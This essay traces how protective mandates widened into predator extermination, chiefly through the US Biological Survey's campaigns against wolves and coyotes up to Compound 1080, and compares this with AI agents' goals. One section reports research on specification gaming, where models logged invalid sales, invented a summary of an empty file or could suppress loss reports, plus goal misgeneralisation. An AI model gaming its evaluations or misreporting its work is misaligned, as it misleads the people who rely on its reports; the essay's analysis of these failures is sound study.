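# How protective goals grow into the elimination of threats: predator eradication and the defensive goals of AI agents

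## What a protective goal is

A protective goal is an instruction to keep a named thing from harm. The thing may be a flock of sheep, a deer herd or a computer network, and the instruction may go to a hired hunter, a government bureau or a piece of software. The same goal can lead to very different actions. When a coyote takes a lamb, a herder may track down and shoot that coyote, then return to the flock. An agency responsible for preventing such losses may instead poison all the coyotes in the county so that none of them takes a lamb next spring. Both are protecting sheep, but the agency kills many animals to prevent losses that haven't happened yet.

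American wolf control moved from something like the herder's practice to something like the agency's. PBS's *Wolf Wars* tells of a farmer in the Ohio River valley who had lost nearly all his sheep and a colt to wolves, and who spent the winter of 1814 digging pit traps to pay them back. By the middle of the twentieth century, government-sponsored extermination had wiped out nearly all the gray wolves in the lower 48 states. (Even the farmer was less exact than the herder in the example, since a pit catches whichever wolf falls in.)

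The following terms distinguish the two practices. The *asset* is what the goal exists to protect, here the flock. A *threat* is anything that could harm the asset, whether or not it has done so, including every coyote in the county as well as bears and stray dogs. An *offender* is an individual shown to have harmed the asset, such as the coyote the herder shot, if it was the one that harmed the flock. The *threat class* is the whole group to which offenders belong, here all the county's coyotes. Congress wrote its 1931 statute on predator control in terms of threat classes. The amended text on GovInfo lists mountain lions, wolves, coyotes, bobcats, gophers and jack rabbits, among other animals.

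The difference between offender and threat class matters more for some animals than for others. Blejwas, Sacks and colleagues (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Selective Removal of Breeding Coyotes in Reducing Sheep Predation*, found that breeding pairs did most of the killing, and only inside their territories or at the edges. Most coyotes in a district may therefore be no danger to a given flock. In Norway, by contrast, a high proportion of lynx, especially males, will eventually kill a sheep if unguarded flocks graze throughout their habitat, according to *Density of Wild Prey Modulates Lynx Kill Rates on Free-Ranging Domestic Sheep*. Because the killing is not limited to a few lynx, shooting them reduces losses only if it reduces the number of lynx. So action against a whole threat class is not always *overbroad*, meaning that it reaches more targets, places or times than protecting the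 asset requires. It may still be overbroad for the lynx, because fencing the sheep, as farmers do in France and Sweden, greatly reduces the losses per lynx.

*Preemptive intervention* is action against a threat before it has harmed the asset. In an assessment of its predator work in New Mexico, the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service draws this distinction by separating "preventive" from "corrective" assistance (APHIS 2021). The evidence for preemptive action can be strong or weak. A herder who fires at a coyote as it seizes a lamb is acting preemptively on about the best evidence possible. Treves, Krofel and McManus grant that such a shot should save the lamb for the moment, but point out that people mostly use lethal methods in other situations, such as after someone has seen a carnivore near livestock, or days after an attack and sometimes far from the spot. Private individuals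 also act preemptively. Of the ranchers surveyed for *Livestock–Carnivore Coexistence*, 24% volunteered that they had killed a jaguar or puma to prevent future losses.

A *side effect* is a change that an intervention causes but that does not count toward or against its goal. According to PBS, the poisoned carcasses that ranchers and agencies left out for wolves also killed eagles, ravens, foxes and bears. These deaths were *non-target kills*, deaths of animals the poison was not meant for. If the goal is only to protect livestock, a dead eagle does not make the campaign more or less successful.

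### Three instructions that sound alike

Someone who wants sheep kept safe might ask for any of three things: to lose as few as possible, to keep losses under a certain number, or to deal with the animals that attack. These goals put different animals at risk and end at different times, if at all, even though they sound like the same request in conversation.

"Minimise losses" has a simple mathematical form. Let L be the amount of the asset lost over a season, and let E[L | a] be the average loss to expect after taking action a. The instruction is to choose

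a* = arg min E[L | a],

that is, whichever available action has the lowest expected loss. Nothing else enters the formula: no eagles, no money, no coyotes except as a cause of dead sheep.

Now suppose that killing does reduce attacks. Write S for the set of coyotes still alive. The supposition is that for every such set, and every coyote i in it,

E[L | S without i] ≤ E[L | S].

Removing one more coyote then either lowers the expected loss or leaves it unchanged. The same is true of each further removal, so a county with no coyotes does at least as well as the same county with any number of them. Removing a coyote known for certain to be harmless wouldn't change the expected loss, but such certainty is hard to get. Even a coyote that has lived beside sheep for years without touching one has some small chance of attacking, and since nothing in the formula weighs against that chance, it is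 enough to favor removing the coyote.

The argument holds only if the goal counts nothing against killing and killing reduces attacks. If the goal also weighs the downsides of each removal (wages, dead eagles, the coyote's own life), killing is worthwhile only while the expected saving outweighs them, and an agent that starts with the most dangerous animals will stop partway down the list. A fixed budget has a similar effect, but a bigger budget the next year lets the agent kill more animals. Whether killing reduces attacks is a question of fact. New coyotes may move into an empty territory, and Treves and colleagues regard it as unresolved in many cases whether killing predators protects owners from future losses. The formula also doesn't favor killing over other methods. Poison would add nothing to a fence that stopped every attack, but if a few attacks still get through, the fence plus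 poison does better than the fence alone.

The goal "keep losses below a limit" sets the target at an acceptable number of losses instead of the lowest achievable one. This general approach is called satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it to language models by optimising one main objective and requiring the others only to meet a threshold.

Nevada once gave its coyote hunters a goal of this type, to protect pronghorn antelope. Spencer and Beach (2006), in *Wildlife Damage Management Protection Efforts for a Vulnerable Pronghorn Antelope Population*, report that a group of citizens, including hunting guides and sportsmen, had first asked for a general campaign of predator control. The federal Wildlife Services programme answered that it acts only to protect an identified resource. The state's wildlife department then ordered a much narrower campaign. One herd had averaged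 12 fawns per 100 does over five years, and the hunters were to kill coyotes until the ratio reached 32 per 100. They worked only around the fawning season, in an area of about 20 miles by 19. They left bobcats alone, although bobcats also kill fawns, because the department had not put them on its list.

The target of 32 was a *stopping rule*, a condition fixed beforehand under which intervention ends. The ratio rose from 23 in 2000, the first year, to 54 in the second, but the hunters continued for three more seasons and stopped only once the department had recorded four years in a row at or above the target. By then they had killed 420 coyotes. The herd recovered, and in 2005, with the hunters gone, it had 70 fawns per 100 does. Spencer and Beach credit the coyote removal, based on a comparison with three neighbouring areas that allowed for rainfall. Both worked for the programme that did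 the killing, and this was one herd, so the case is better evidence that an agency can work to a limit than that coyotes had caused the herd's problems.

The opening section of the current federal law, the *Animal Damage Control Act*, lets the Secretary of Agriculture run a programme on injurious animals and "take any action the Secretary considers necessary". It contains no figure comparable to the number 32. Such open wording leaves room for *scope creep*, the gradual widening of a mandate's targets, territory or purposes.

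A limit on losses lets an agent stop killing coyotes but doesn't require it to, because killing every coyote in the county also keeps losses under the limit. Under uncertainty, the goal can also become minimisation again. If an agent is told to make as sure as possible that losses stay under the limit, it has a reason to keep killing, since each coyote removed makes that slightly more certain. To avoid this, whoever writes the instruction has to specify an acceptable chance of failure as well as an acceptable loss.

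The goal "respond to attacks" doesn't specify a level of loss. The herder waits for an attack, acts against the offender and then stops, so a coyote that never attacks never becomes a target. The drawback is that at least one lamb dies before the herder acts, and losses have no limit if attacks keep coming. The rule also depends on finding the offender. A hunter who shoots the first coyote seen near the pasture on Thursday, for a lamb that died on Monday, may really be acting preemptively, since that coyote may not have attacked.

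### How an AI agent gets its goal, and how the goal goes wrong

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little or no human supervision. The standard textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is broader. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) reports it as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products in use, more strictly requires a system to do most tasks independently, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. Many current agents are built around a language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Other software turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file, running a command or blocking a network address.

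Developers shape an AI agent's aims through training. In reinforcement learning they use a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the agent does, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people rating answers. Later a user gives the model a written instruction, such as "keep intruders off this network", but the model already has certain tendencies from training. An agent's *specification* is the exact statement of what it should achieve and what it may do, though in practice people write down only part of it.

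An old worry about specifications is that they leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth leaving alone. An agent optimising for one aspect of a large environment may therefore disrupt the rest for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. Predator eradication kills the county's last harmless coyote, and eagles too, because its goal likewise leaves out their survival.

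An agent can also score well without doing the job. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this specification gaming and defines it as an action that developers or users did not intend but that an evaluation scores highly. The researchers built eight settings in which models could do this. In one, a model short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter could reach it by logging invalid sales. In another, a model had to summarise an article but was given an empty file, and some models made up a summary. Every leading model tested gamed its specification in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling models not to exploit the flaw reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Because the researchers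 designed the settings to reward cheating, the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

Likewise, a guard scored on reported losses can do as well by suppressing the reports as by preventing the losses. Bounding the reward does not remove this problem. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards, which an agent cannot accumulate without limit, because they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a bounded reward modelled on the relief of hunger and found across several tasks that learning agents still obtained the relief without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

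Written instructions can fail simply because they are incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) treats a task as a full set of requirements, only some of which the user has stated. A user who says "Keep coyotes off the sheep", for example, may also want the neighbour's dog left unharmed. An agent that executes the instruction literally considers only the stated requirements. A better agent uses them as evidence of the unstated ones, which it investigates before any harm is done.

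An agent may end up pursuing a different goal from the one specified, even when the specification is faultless. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common belief that a model trained on an objective will optimise that objective, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. This matters for the formula for minimising losses, which describes what a perfect optimiser would do with the instruction. A trained agent may fall short of that or pursue something else.

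### What predator control can show about AI

A wildlife agency is a poor model of a software agent in many ways. It has a payroll and an annual appropriation, and ranchers can lobby the legislature that funds it. But comparisons between things this different are common in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists historical case comparison, modelling and simulation among the tools of evidence-based policymaking. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that the comparison was often useful for supplying concepts or warning of failed approaches, and that neither use requires the technologies to be closely alike.

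Hatz also lists the standard cautions about drawing lessons from history: there are no direct counterfactuals, a single case is a sample of one, and the surviving record may be biased. All three apply to coyotes. We can't observe what would have happened if the 1931 statute had included a stopping rule. Much of the record comes from the agencies themselves, and historians write more about campaigns that went badly than about those that quietly finished.

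Historical cases are therefore evidence about mechanisms. They can show how a certain kind of mandate widened when people with budgets carried it out, and sometimes why, but they cannot give the probability that an AI agent will do the same. Estimating that requires asking whether each cause would also apply to software. Officials' interest in next year's appropriation has no obvious counterpart in a program, but the arithmetic of minimising losses is the same for anything that follows it.

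## The US Biological Survey's campaign against wolves and coyotes, 1885 to 1931

The federal agency that poisoned the West's coyotes began as a research office. According to *United States Biological Survey*, edited by Schmidly, Tydeman and Gardner (2016), Congress gave the Department of Agriculture $5,000 in 1885 to study birds and farming. C. Hart Merriam, a physician and naturalist, took charge of the work, and the office became the Bureau of Biological Survey in 1905. According to Mastroni's *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940* (2012), its early staff mapped where North American animals lived and worked out which of them helped or harmed farmers. They also studied ways of poisoning pests but for twenty years left the poisoning to others.

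Some of the Biological Survey's advice did not involve killing. In 1905 its *Coyotes in Their Economic Relations* gave the coyote's beneficial habits their own section, next to the one on its injurious habits. In his covering letter, Merriam recommended coyote-proof fences. He thought they would probably be cheap enough to replace herding, and that the same land could then carry more sheep.

The killing began outside the Survey in 1905, when the Forest Service hired trappers to kill wolves on the grazing lands of the national forests, as Dunlap (1984) recounts in *Values for Varmints*. Two years later the Survey's Vernon Bailey wrote a manual for hunters, rangers and ranchers on trapping and poisoning wolves and finding their dens. In *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves*, Bailey (1907) aimed to reduce wolves until they were no longer "a serious menace to stock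 raising", which is a limit on losses, though a vague one. He added that nobody should expect complete extermination on the western range in the near future, which suggests that he thought it was out of reach, but not that he would have objected to it.

Bailey's figures also show why ranchers wanted something stronger than the usual bounties. Wyoming had paid $67,866 in bounties on 20,819 wolves over eleven years, yet he saw no marked decline in their numbers. In some years the state ran out of bounty money, which removed the incentive to hunt.

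Congress paid for experiments in predator control in 1914 and for actual control in 1915. The 1915 appropriation required the Survey to spend at least $125,000 killing wolves, coyotes and other animals that harmed farming or livestock. It limited this work to national forests and other public land but set no condition for ending it.

The Survey divided the West into nine districts, each under an inspector who hired hunters on salary. A. F. Averill, chief inspector for Oregon and Washington, defended the arrangement in the *Oregonian* in April 1917. According to Binus (2005), Averill thought bounties were an inefficient way to exterminate predators and wanted salaried hunters under federal oversight. Salaried hunters also have more reason than bounty hunters to keep hunting when predators become scarce, because their pay doesn't fall as each animal takes longer to find.

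The hunters used traps, guns and poison, and dug out dens in the breeding season. One poison station could kill several animals, while a trap held only one, as Feldman (2007) explains in *Public opinion, the Leopold Report, and the reform of federal predator control*. The Survey's field instructions, which Redington and Young (1931) set out in *Information for the Guidance of Field Men and Cooperators*, describe the standard bait station. The hunter put out a decoy, often the carcass of a worn-out horse. Around it he hid small pieces of fat laced with strychnine, in slight hollows under flat stones or scraps of hide, where coyotes and wolves would find them but birds could not reach them. He had to keep the stations away from woods and water, where foxes, skunks and minks lived, and to destroy as many baits as he could when he finished. The Survey's critics disputed how closely hunters followed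 these rules.

Edward Nelson, the Survey's chief, reported for 1918 that the 250 to 350 hunters had killed 20,241 coyotes, 3,432 bobcats, 849 wolves, 85 mountain lions, 41 bears and 30 lynxes, according to a column in High Country News (2015). These figures appear to cover one year. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921) gives a total of 156,150 animals for the first six years, including 133,604 coyotes and 3,630 wolves.

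### How the mandate widened

The first extension came within months, and for a good reason. Rabies had been spreading among coyotes since about 1910, and by January 1916 it covered an area of roughly 400 by 250 miles in the Northwest. People had caught it, and many ranchers had lost stock. In a letter printed in McAdoo's *Destruction of Predatory Animals for Suppression of Rabies* (1916), the Secretary of Agriculture asked for another $75,000 to destroy predators on public lands, national forests "and elsewhere". Congress agreed, and the money paid for 5 more inspectors and 190 more hunters, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *To Exterminate Rabid Coyotes* (1916). The Secretary warned in the same letter that without at least $125,000 more for the following year, much of the first year's work would lose its value. The Survey would use that argument again, since each year's spending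 becomes a reason for the next if coyotes come back whenever the killing stops.

Coyotes soon became the hunters' main target, though historians differ on when and why. Michael Robinson, who works for a conservation group, writes in the chapter on predator control in Schmidly and colleagues that the Survey had nearly eliminated wolves by the early 1920s and then blamed coyotes for growing losses. Dunlap puts the change earlier. He writes that hunters had nearly wiped out the large predators before 1915, and that only coyotes were numerous enough to justify the appropriations. The kill figures fit Dunlap's timing better, since coyotes were already 82% of the animals in the 1918 report. The law had also named coyotes from the start, so the shift from wolves to coyotes changed what hunters did more than it changed their mandate.

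The response to a complaint about some animals could kill others too, as a story the Biological Survey (1922) told with some pride shows. Cattle raisers in Arizona telegraphed that wolves were doing much damage. An inspector and a hunter put out a line of poison, which killed three wolves and several coyotes within days. The hunter stayed and trapped four more wolves, so that the whole pack of seven was dead within a month. Perhaps all seven wolves had been killing cattle, but the coyotes died because they ate bait put out in response to a complaint about wolves.

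By 1924 the Survey was justifying its work with averages that covered every member of a species. W. B. Bell, one of its biologists, told a meeting of mammalogists that each coyote or bobcat did $50 of damage a year and each wolf or mountain lion $1,000. The estimate had won "very general acceptance", he said in remarks released by the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1924). With such an average there is no need to look for an offender. Every coyote is worth $50 dead, including one that has never touched a lamb. (Blejwas and colleagues' later finding that breeding pairs did most of the killing suggests how badly an average can describe a single coyote.)

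The figure of $1,000 had appeared 17 years earlier in Bailey's manual. Bailey based it on only four wolves, which crossed one mesa in New Mexico every few nights. From his own observations and what ranchers told him, he judged that each wolf killed a calf, yearling or cow every three days, or about 100 a year, and he priced them all as calves at $10. This was a reasonable guess for four wolves in good cattle country, but if Bell's figure came from it, the department had applied it to every wolf in the West and to mountain lions as well.

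The Survey wrote a narrower rule for bears than for wolves and coyotes. In its 1931 instructions, it told hunters to kill only the bears responsible for damage, and no more of them than necessary to stop the destruction of livestock. It also ruled out poison for bears. This rule targeted offenders and set a point at which the killing should stop. For coyotes and wolves, the Survey told hunters to concentrate on places with serious damage, but did not require them to identify the animals responsible. Its stated reason for treating bears this way was that states ordinarily classed them as game. Sportsmen wanted bears alive, so killing one counted against the Survey's work, unlike killing a coyote.

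The list of assets to be protected also grew. The 1915 appropriation was meant to protect agriculture and animal husbandry. Bailey had already listed game among wolves' victims in 1907, and by the 1920s the department was counting game in its loss estimates. Feldman traces this to the conservation thinking of the period, which treated deer and pronghorn as a crop to manage for the largest yield, and to sportsmen's clubs that joined ranchers in asking for predator control. In 1920 Aldo Leopold, then a young forester and later a founder of modern environmentalism, called for exterminating wolves and mountain lions throughout the West.

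The campaign's territory was the last thing to expand. The 1915 money was for federal land, and the Survey argued that the government owed its neighbours protection from animals that bred there. Redington and Young called the public domain a set of "breeding reservoirs" from which predators reinfested private ranches. Bailey had examined a version of this idea in 1907 and rejected it for the northern forest reserves, because the wolves there denned mainly in the open foothills below the trees. He did find wolves breeding on reserves in New Mexico and Arizona, and his map does not rule out breeding on other public land. If predators cross the boundary, they can also return to federal land from private land, so a hunter who clears only the federal side will have to come back. In 1931 Congress authorised the work on state and private land too.

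### Who paid the hunters

In 1918 the Survey began joint projects with states, counties and local livestock associations. The Survey equipped the trapper, and these "cooperators" put up most of the money, usually from a tax on local livestock. Dunlap reports that by the mid-1920s their contributions made up a quarter of the Survey's total budget. Redington and Young wrote in 1931 that for predator and rodent control alone, the cooperators' money had far exceeded the Treasury's. In 1940, according to Feldman, cooperators gave $632,115 for predator control and the federal government gave $398,360.

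This gave the Survey a new set of clients. Its scientists had always been close to the universities, exchanging people and specimens with them. But the woolgrowers were better able to persuade the Survey, because they paid many of its bills and had western congressmen to speak for them. Dunlap thinks the scientists "inevitably became less important". Robinson goes further, writing that the pooled money secured the Survey's loyalty to the livestock industry.

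Mastroni's history shows, however, that stockmen backed predator control but often fought the wildlife refuges that the Survey also managed, while sportsmen liked the refuges but disliked the hunting rules. He concludes that an agency ordered both to kill and to protect wildlife could never count on lasting allies. That is persuasive for the Survey as a whole, but stockmen and the Survey's control staff agreed on killing predators, and disputes over grazing land did not protect coyotes.

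Ranchers might have wanted to stop the work once it cost more than the livestock it saved, but they had less reason to because a livestock tax spread the bill over every owner in the district and Washington covered part of it. Ranchers also supplied much of the evidence that the money was well spent. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Thousands of Wild Animals Destroyed*, a text for newspapers, based its claim of savings on "the estimates of farmers and stockmen themselves".

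### The mammalogists object

The first organised opposition came in 1924, when a group of zoologists who knew the Survey well, many of them westerners, attacked the poisoning at a meeting of the American Society of Mammalogists. Several of the Survey's own scientists had met in 1918 to plan the society, and Merriam was its first president. Joseph Grinnell, who directed the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, did much of the organising but kept his role hidden to protect his museum from angry state legislators.

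The Survey's critics charged that it was exterminating predators locally while calling it control, and that some subspecies might already have disappeared before anyone had studied them. Poison also killed badgers, skunks and other fur-bearing animals that trappers depended on. The critics expected rodents to multiply once their predators were dead, leaving less grass for cattle and sheep. They did not object to predator control in principle, and some were willing to accept the loss of the wolf. A. Brazier Howell, an anatomist who later led the protest, conceded that wolves and mountain lions were "truly killers".

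E. A. Goldman, answering for the Survey, said that large predators "no longer have a place in our advancing civilization" because they took too much livestock and game. He admitted that control might cause "local extermination" but denied that the Survey meant to kill off any species. He argued that wolves and mountain lions would survive in Canada and Mexico even if the United States lost them, and that the coyote was in no danger. He added that ranchers had been killing predators for decades and the Survey had only taken over the job.

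Much of this was true. Wolves survived in Canada, and the campaign never came close to eliminating the coyote. The assurance about Mexico was weaker than it sounded, because according to Robinson the Survey began helping American ranchers there kill wolves in 1924. Goldman's last point also undercut the department's own claims, since it could hardly credit its hunters with all the savings if ranchers had nearly exterminated the wolves without federal help.

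The argument soon centered on what coyotes ate. In Bell's figures, which were the larger set, 12,478 of 36,589 food items from coyote stomachs were parts of domestic animals, mostly sheep and goats, and fewer were rodents. Bobcats had eaten more rodents than domestic animals, with 2,043 rodents and 677 pieces of domestic animals among 3,990 items.

Two of the mammalogists, Joseph Dixon and E. Raymond Hall, criticized the coyote figures. Hunters had killed many of the animals with poisoned bait made from the flesh of livestock, so the stomachs contained livestock. Bell's bobcat table listed some of the bait under "miscellaneous", which shows that the Survey knew of the problem, but trappers may not have been able to tell bait from prey reliably. Even mutton that wasn't bait doesn't prove that the coyote killed the sheep, since coyotes also eat carrion.

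The best evidence on the quality of the data comes from the private notes of Tracy Storer, a zoologist who visited the Survey's food laboratory in May 1930. Dunlap treats him as fairly neutral. Storer learned that trappers in the field did most of the examinations and left a quarter to a third of the contents unidentified. Waldo McAtee, who ran the laboratory, refused to accept the trappers' observations. Storer also noticed that the reports hardly mentioned skunks, although he thought anyone who trapped or poisoned coyotes in the West would also get many skunks.

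The Survey called its non-target kills negligible. Howell replied that trappers had no incentive to search for the bodies and every reason to overlook them. That is a sound objection to the Survey's figures, but it doesn't provide better ones. The Survey's field men estimated that more than 8,000 private individuals were poisoning fur-bearers without supervision, compared with about 300 government hunters who used poison. If that estimate was even roughly right, anyone who found a dead badger on the range had little basis for saying who had killed it.

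The critics had no better proof for their own main claim, that coyotes held rodents in check. A committee of the society, with members from both camps, took until 1928 to report, partly because animal ecology was a new subject and no one had good counts of predators and prey in the same place over time. In its joint report, the committee said only that predators had some value and deserved sanctuaries. Its three members from outside the government added a supplement in which they called the Survey's work an extermination campaign based on false data and complained that the loss estimates came from people with every reason to exaggerate. Paul Redington, who had become the Survey's chief in 1927, answered that livestock needed protection at once and that research before control was unnecessary.

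Later, better studies of predation supported neither side. Paul Errington began counting bobwhite quail in 1929 and found that food and shelter largely determined how many survived the winter, while the number of predators seemed to matter little. If the same was true of rodents, the mammalogists had overrated the coyote as a control on mice, and if it was true of other game, killing predators would not have produced much more of it.

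### The mice of Kern County

In January 1927, an outbreak of mice in Kern County, California, looked like a test case for the dispute. The Survey had run a predator-control campaign there in 1924 and 1925. The mice spread from a dry lake bed into the surrounding country and overran shops and houses. Crushed mice made the roads too slippery to use, and people trapped or poisoned two tons at a single warehouse. Late that month, after weeks of trenching and poisoning, officials thought 30 to 50 million were still alive, the Associated Press reported in *California Sets Out to Poison 30 to 50 Million Remaining Mice*.

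Hall arrived shortly after the peak. He agreed that the lake bed had given the mice plenty of food and cover, but he thought the lack of predators mattered most, and he blamed the Survey and local farmers for killing those predators. Stanley Piper of the Survey came a week later and attributed the outbreak to the food and the long grass. He said that animal numbers had risen and crashed long before people interfered, and that people had to manage the land because they now dominated it. He pointed to the Survey's poisoning of the mice.

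In January 1923 the birdwatcher Allan Brooks counted 120 hawks in the air at once at Snelling, about 180 miles to the north, and found coyotes, skunks and weasels plentiful too. In *Can Hawks Prevent Mouse Plagues?* (Brooks, 1927), he argued that so many mouse-eaters could not have prevented the plague, because it came only four years later. John Tyler, a birdwatcher who lived in the region, replied in an article of the same title (Tyler, 1928) that conditions had changed greatly in those four years. He described a drought that starved out small mammals and then the birds that hunted them. Along one stream bed, six nesting pairs of Swainson's hawks had fallen to one. The drought also dried up Buena Vista Lake, and farmers planted the rich bottom with grain and Sudan grass. The surviving mice therefore had abundant food and cover while hawks were few and poisoning campaigns had greatly reduced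 the four-footed predators.

Tyler's account is the most convincing of the four, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Food became plentiful just when predators became scarce, so it's impossible to separate the two causes from a single outbreak. Drought, rather than the Survey, had removed many of the hawks. Measuring the effect of the coyote poisoning would have required a comparison with a similar lake bed where nobody had poisoned coyotes.

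The episode does illustrate how the Survey handled the side effects of its work. Bell had told the mammalogists in 1924 that predators were no longer needed to control rodents, because modern methods could do it. So even if Hall was right that killing coyotes had helped produce the mice, the Survey's remedy was to poison the mice as well.

### Extermination and the ten-year plan

By the late 1920s "extermination" had become an awkward word for the Survey. At a conference of field staff in Ogden, Utah, in April 1928, Redington asked the Survey to stop using it, though he had used it before Congress in 1927. Robinson reports that officials, who had previously used "extermination" and "control" interchangeably, adopted "control" instead. Jenks Cameron's 1929 book on the Survey called the campaign "extermination", and Goldman dismissed Cameron as probably a "hack writer".

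The Survey was then asking for much more money. At Congress's request, it drew up a ten-year programme against predators and rodents, and in January 1929 the Secretary of Agriculture recommended spending $1,378,700 a year on it. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Jardine Recommends Appropriation for Predatory Animal Control* (1929) put annual losses of livestock and game to predators at $30 million and the return on past control at more than $10 for every dollar spent. It stated that the plan would make the damage negligible and, in many cases, end it completely, but that the department did not contemplate "complete eradication", which would be neither practicable nor advisable in some areas.

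Some of the release's figures are hard to believe, including its claim that the Survey's hunters had killed more than a million coyotes in 12 years. The department's own count was 133,604 by late 1921, and Feldman gives about 35,000 a year for the mid-1920s, which would bring the total to roughly 400,000. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1945), the Survey's successor, later counted about 1.67 million for the thirty years to 1945, which included the much larger kills of the Second World War. Perhaps the million included a guess at the number of poisoned coyotes that no one found.

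In 1930 the Survey asked Congress for $1 million a year for ten years. It argued that an intensive campaign would reduce predators to a very low level, after which control costs would fall drastically and stay low. This was the closest it came to a stopping rule, but it didn't specify the number of coyotes or dead sheep at which the campaign would end.

Howell sent Redington and Congress a petition from 148 scientists, who called control "greatly and dangerously overdone". He and Hall testified that spring, with little effect. They had evidence of dead fur-bearers and broken field rules, but could not show that the programme lost money or endangered the land, and the only alternative they offered was more care. Ranchers described their losses vividly, and few congressmen wanted to defend animals seen as useless.

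The mammalogists discovered one weakness in the economic case only when they toured the West to inspect the Survey's work. In Colorado, T. Donald Carter found that sheep ranchers hated coyotes and supported the poisoning. Cattlemen, with the wolves all but gone, worried more about the rodents and rabbits that coyotes ate, because those animals competed with cattle for grass. The term "livestock" had covered both sheep and cattle, which faced different threats, so killing a coyote might help a sheep rancher at a neighbouring cattleman's expense.

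The Animal Damage Control Act became law on 2 March 1931. The text on GovInfo authorises the "eradication, suppression, or bringing under control" of the listed animals, on private as well as public land, to protect crops, stock, game, fur-bearing animals and birds. It allows spending of up to $1 million a year through 1941. Protecting the animals that the mammalogists said the poison was killing thus became one of the legal reasons for using it. Because of the Depression, Congress appropriated less than the Survey had hoped, although Robinson says New Deal money more than made up the difference. Costs did not fall as promised. In 1942, the year after the ten-year plan ended, the federal programme killed 111,076 coyotes, the most it ever recorded.

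Two months after the Act passed, the mammalogists again condemned the Survey's field practices. Redington replied in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Biological Survey Improves Practices in Predator Control* (1931) that the joint inspection had found little evidence of harm to fur-bearers and that his men were already using less poison. He said the Survey was "not working for the extermination of any species" and wanted only reasonable control that would "keep to the minimum" the damage to farmers, stockmen and useful wildlife.

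Redington's denial and his critics' accusation can both be true, because he was speaking of species and they were mostly speaking of places. The field instructions of April 1931 make the same distinction, ruling out "general extermination" but allowing "local eradication". An agency could kill every wolf in Colorado, and then every wolf in Utah, without breaking a promise not to exterminate the species. Redington's statement of the goal matters more than his denial, because keeping damage "to the minimum" means minimising losses, and only the word "reasonable" limits that goal.

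Whether the Survey intended extermination from the start depends on the animal. For wolves, the evidence is strong by 1924, when Goldman said openly that large predators had no place left, but weaker for 1907, when Bailey wanted fewer wolves and less damage. Officials said throughout that they could not exterminate coyotes because the animals were too wary and widespread, and they were right. But the reasons for killing coyotes grew in number, and the area where hunters could kill them expanded.

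## Poison, official reviews and the federal programme since 1939

In 1939 the federal coyote campaign moved from the Department of Agriculture to the Department of the Interior, where it became a division of the new Fish and Wildlife Service. It still served sheep owners, who wanted coyotes exterminated at the lowest possible price, as Dunlap recounts in *American Wildlife Policy and Environmental Ideology* (1986). Hunters killed a record 111,076 coyotes in 1942, just as the war was making their usual methods harder to keep up. Traps and ammunition were scarce, and herders left for the army or better wages just as demand for wool and mutton rose.

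The Service's Denver laboratory had been looking since 1937 for a way to protect lambing grounds high in the mountains. Snow closed the passes until shortly before lambing, so hunters couldn't get there in time to do much, but a poisoned carcass left in the autumn would kill coyotes all winter. Thallium sulphate cut losses to predators in the test areas by 75% to 96%, but it killed slowly and painfully. Weldon Robinson, who ran the trials, found 673 dead coyotes and 57 other dead animals around the bait stations in 1944, including 24 dogs, 4 eagles and 4 hawks. He admitted that the counts were incomplete and biased towards coyotes. He still advised the Service to use thallium, under careful supervision, because ranchers would otherwise use it themselves and the Service would be blamed for the dead dogs.

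### Compound 1080

Sodium fluoroacetate, a wartime rat poison known as Compound 1080 after its laboratory number, was far deadlier to dogs and their relatives than to most other animals. It had no taste or smell, and 1.6 grams was enough to poison 100 pounds of horsemeat so that a few mouthfuls would kill a coyote. The Service had 16,668 bait stations on the range in 1950. If each held 100 pounds of meat, they needed about 27 kilograms of poison in total.

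1080 was attractive partly because it was potent and cheap, and partly because a bait station worked unattended for months. Coyotes travel widely in winter, so one carcass could serve a large area. Nobody had to find out which coyote had killed a lamb, or whether any had. A station set out in November protected lambs that had not yet been born. The stations were therefore a preemptive intervention against a whole class of threats. Wagner (1972), in *Coyotes and Sheep*, describes 1080 as the only method that agents used almost entirely for reducing coyote numbers in general.

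1080 had no antidote and dissolved in water, which worried the Service enough to delay general use until 1947. The Service therefore let agents use it against predators only west of the 100th meridian, and only where losses were serious and other methods had failed. They could put out no more than one bait station per township, an area of 36 square miles, away from roads, buildings and water. A regional director had to approve each site. Trained agents had to set the baits late in the autumn, collect them early in the spring and burn what was left. Monsanto, the manufacturer, agreed to sell only to government agencies and licensed exterminators.

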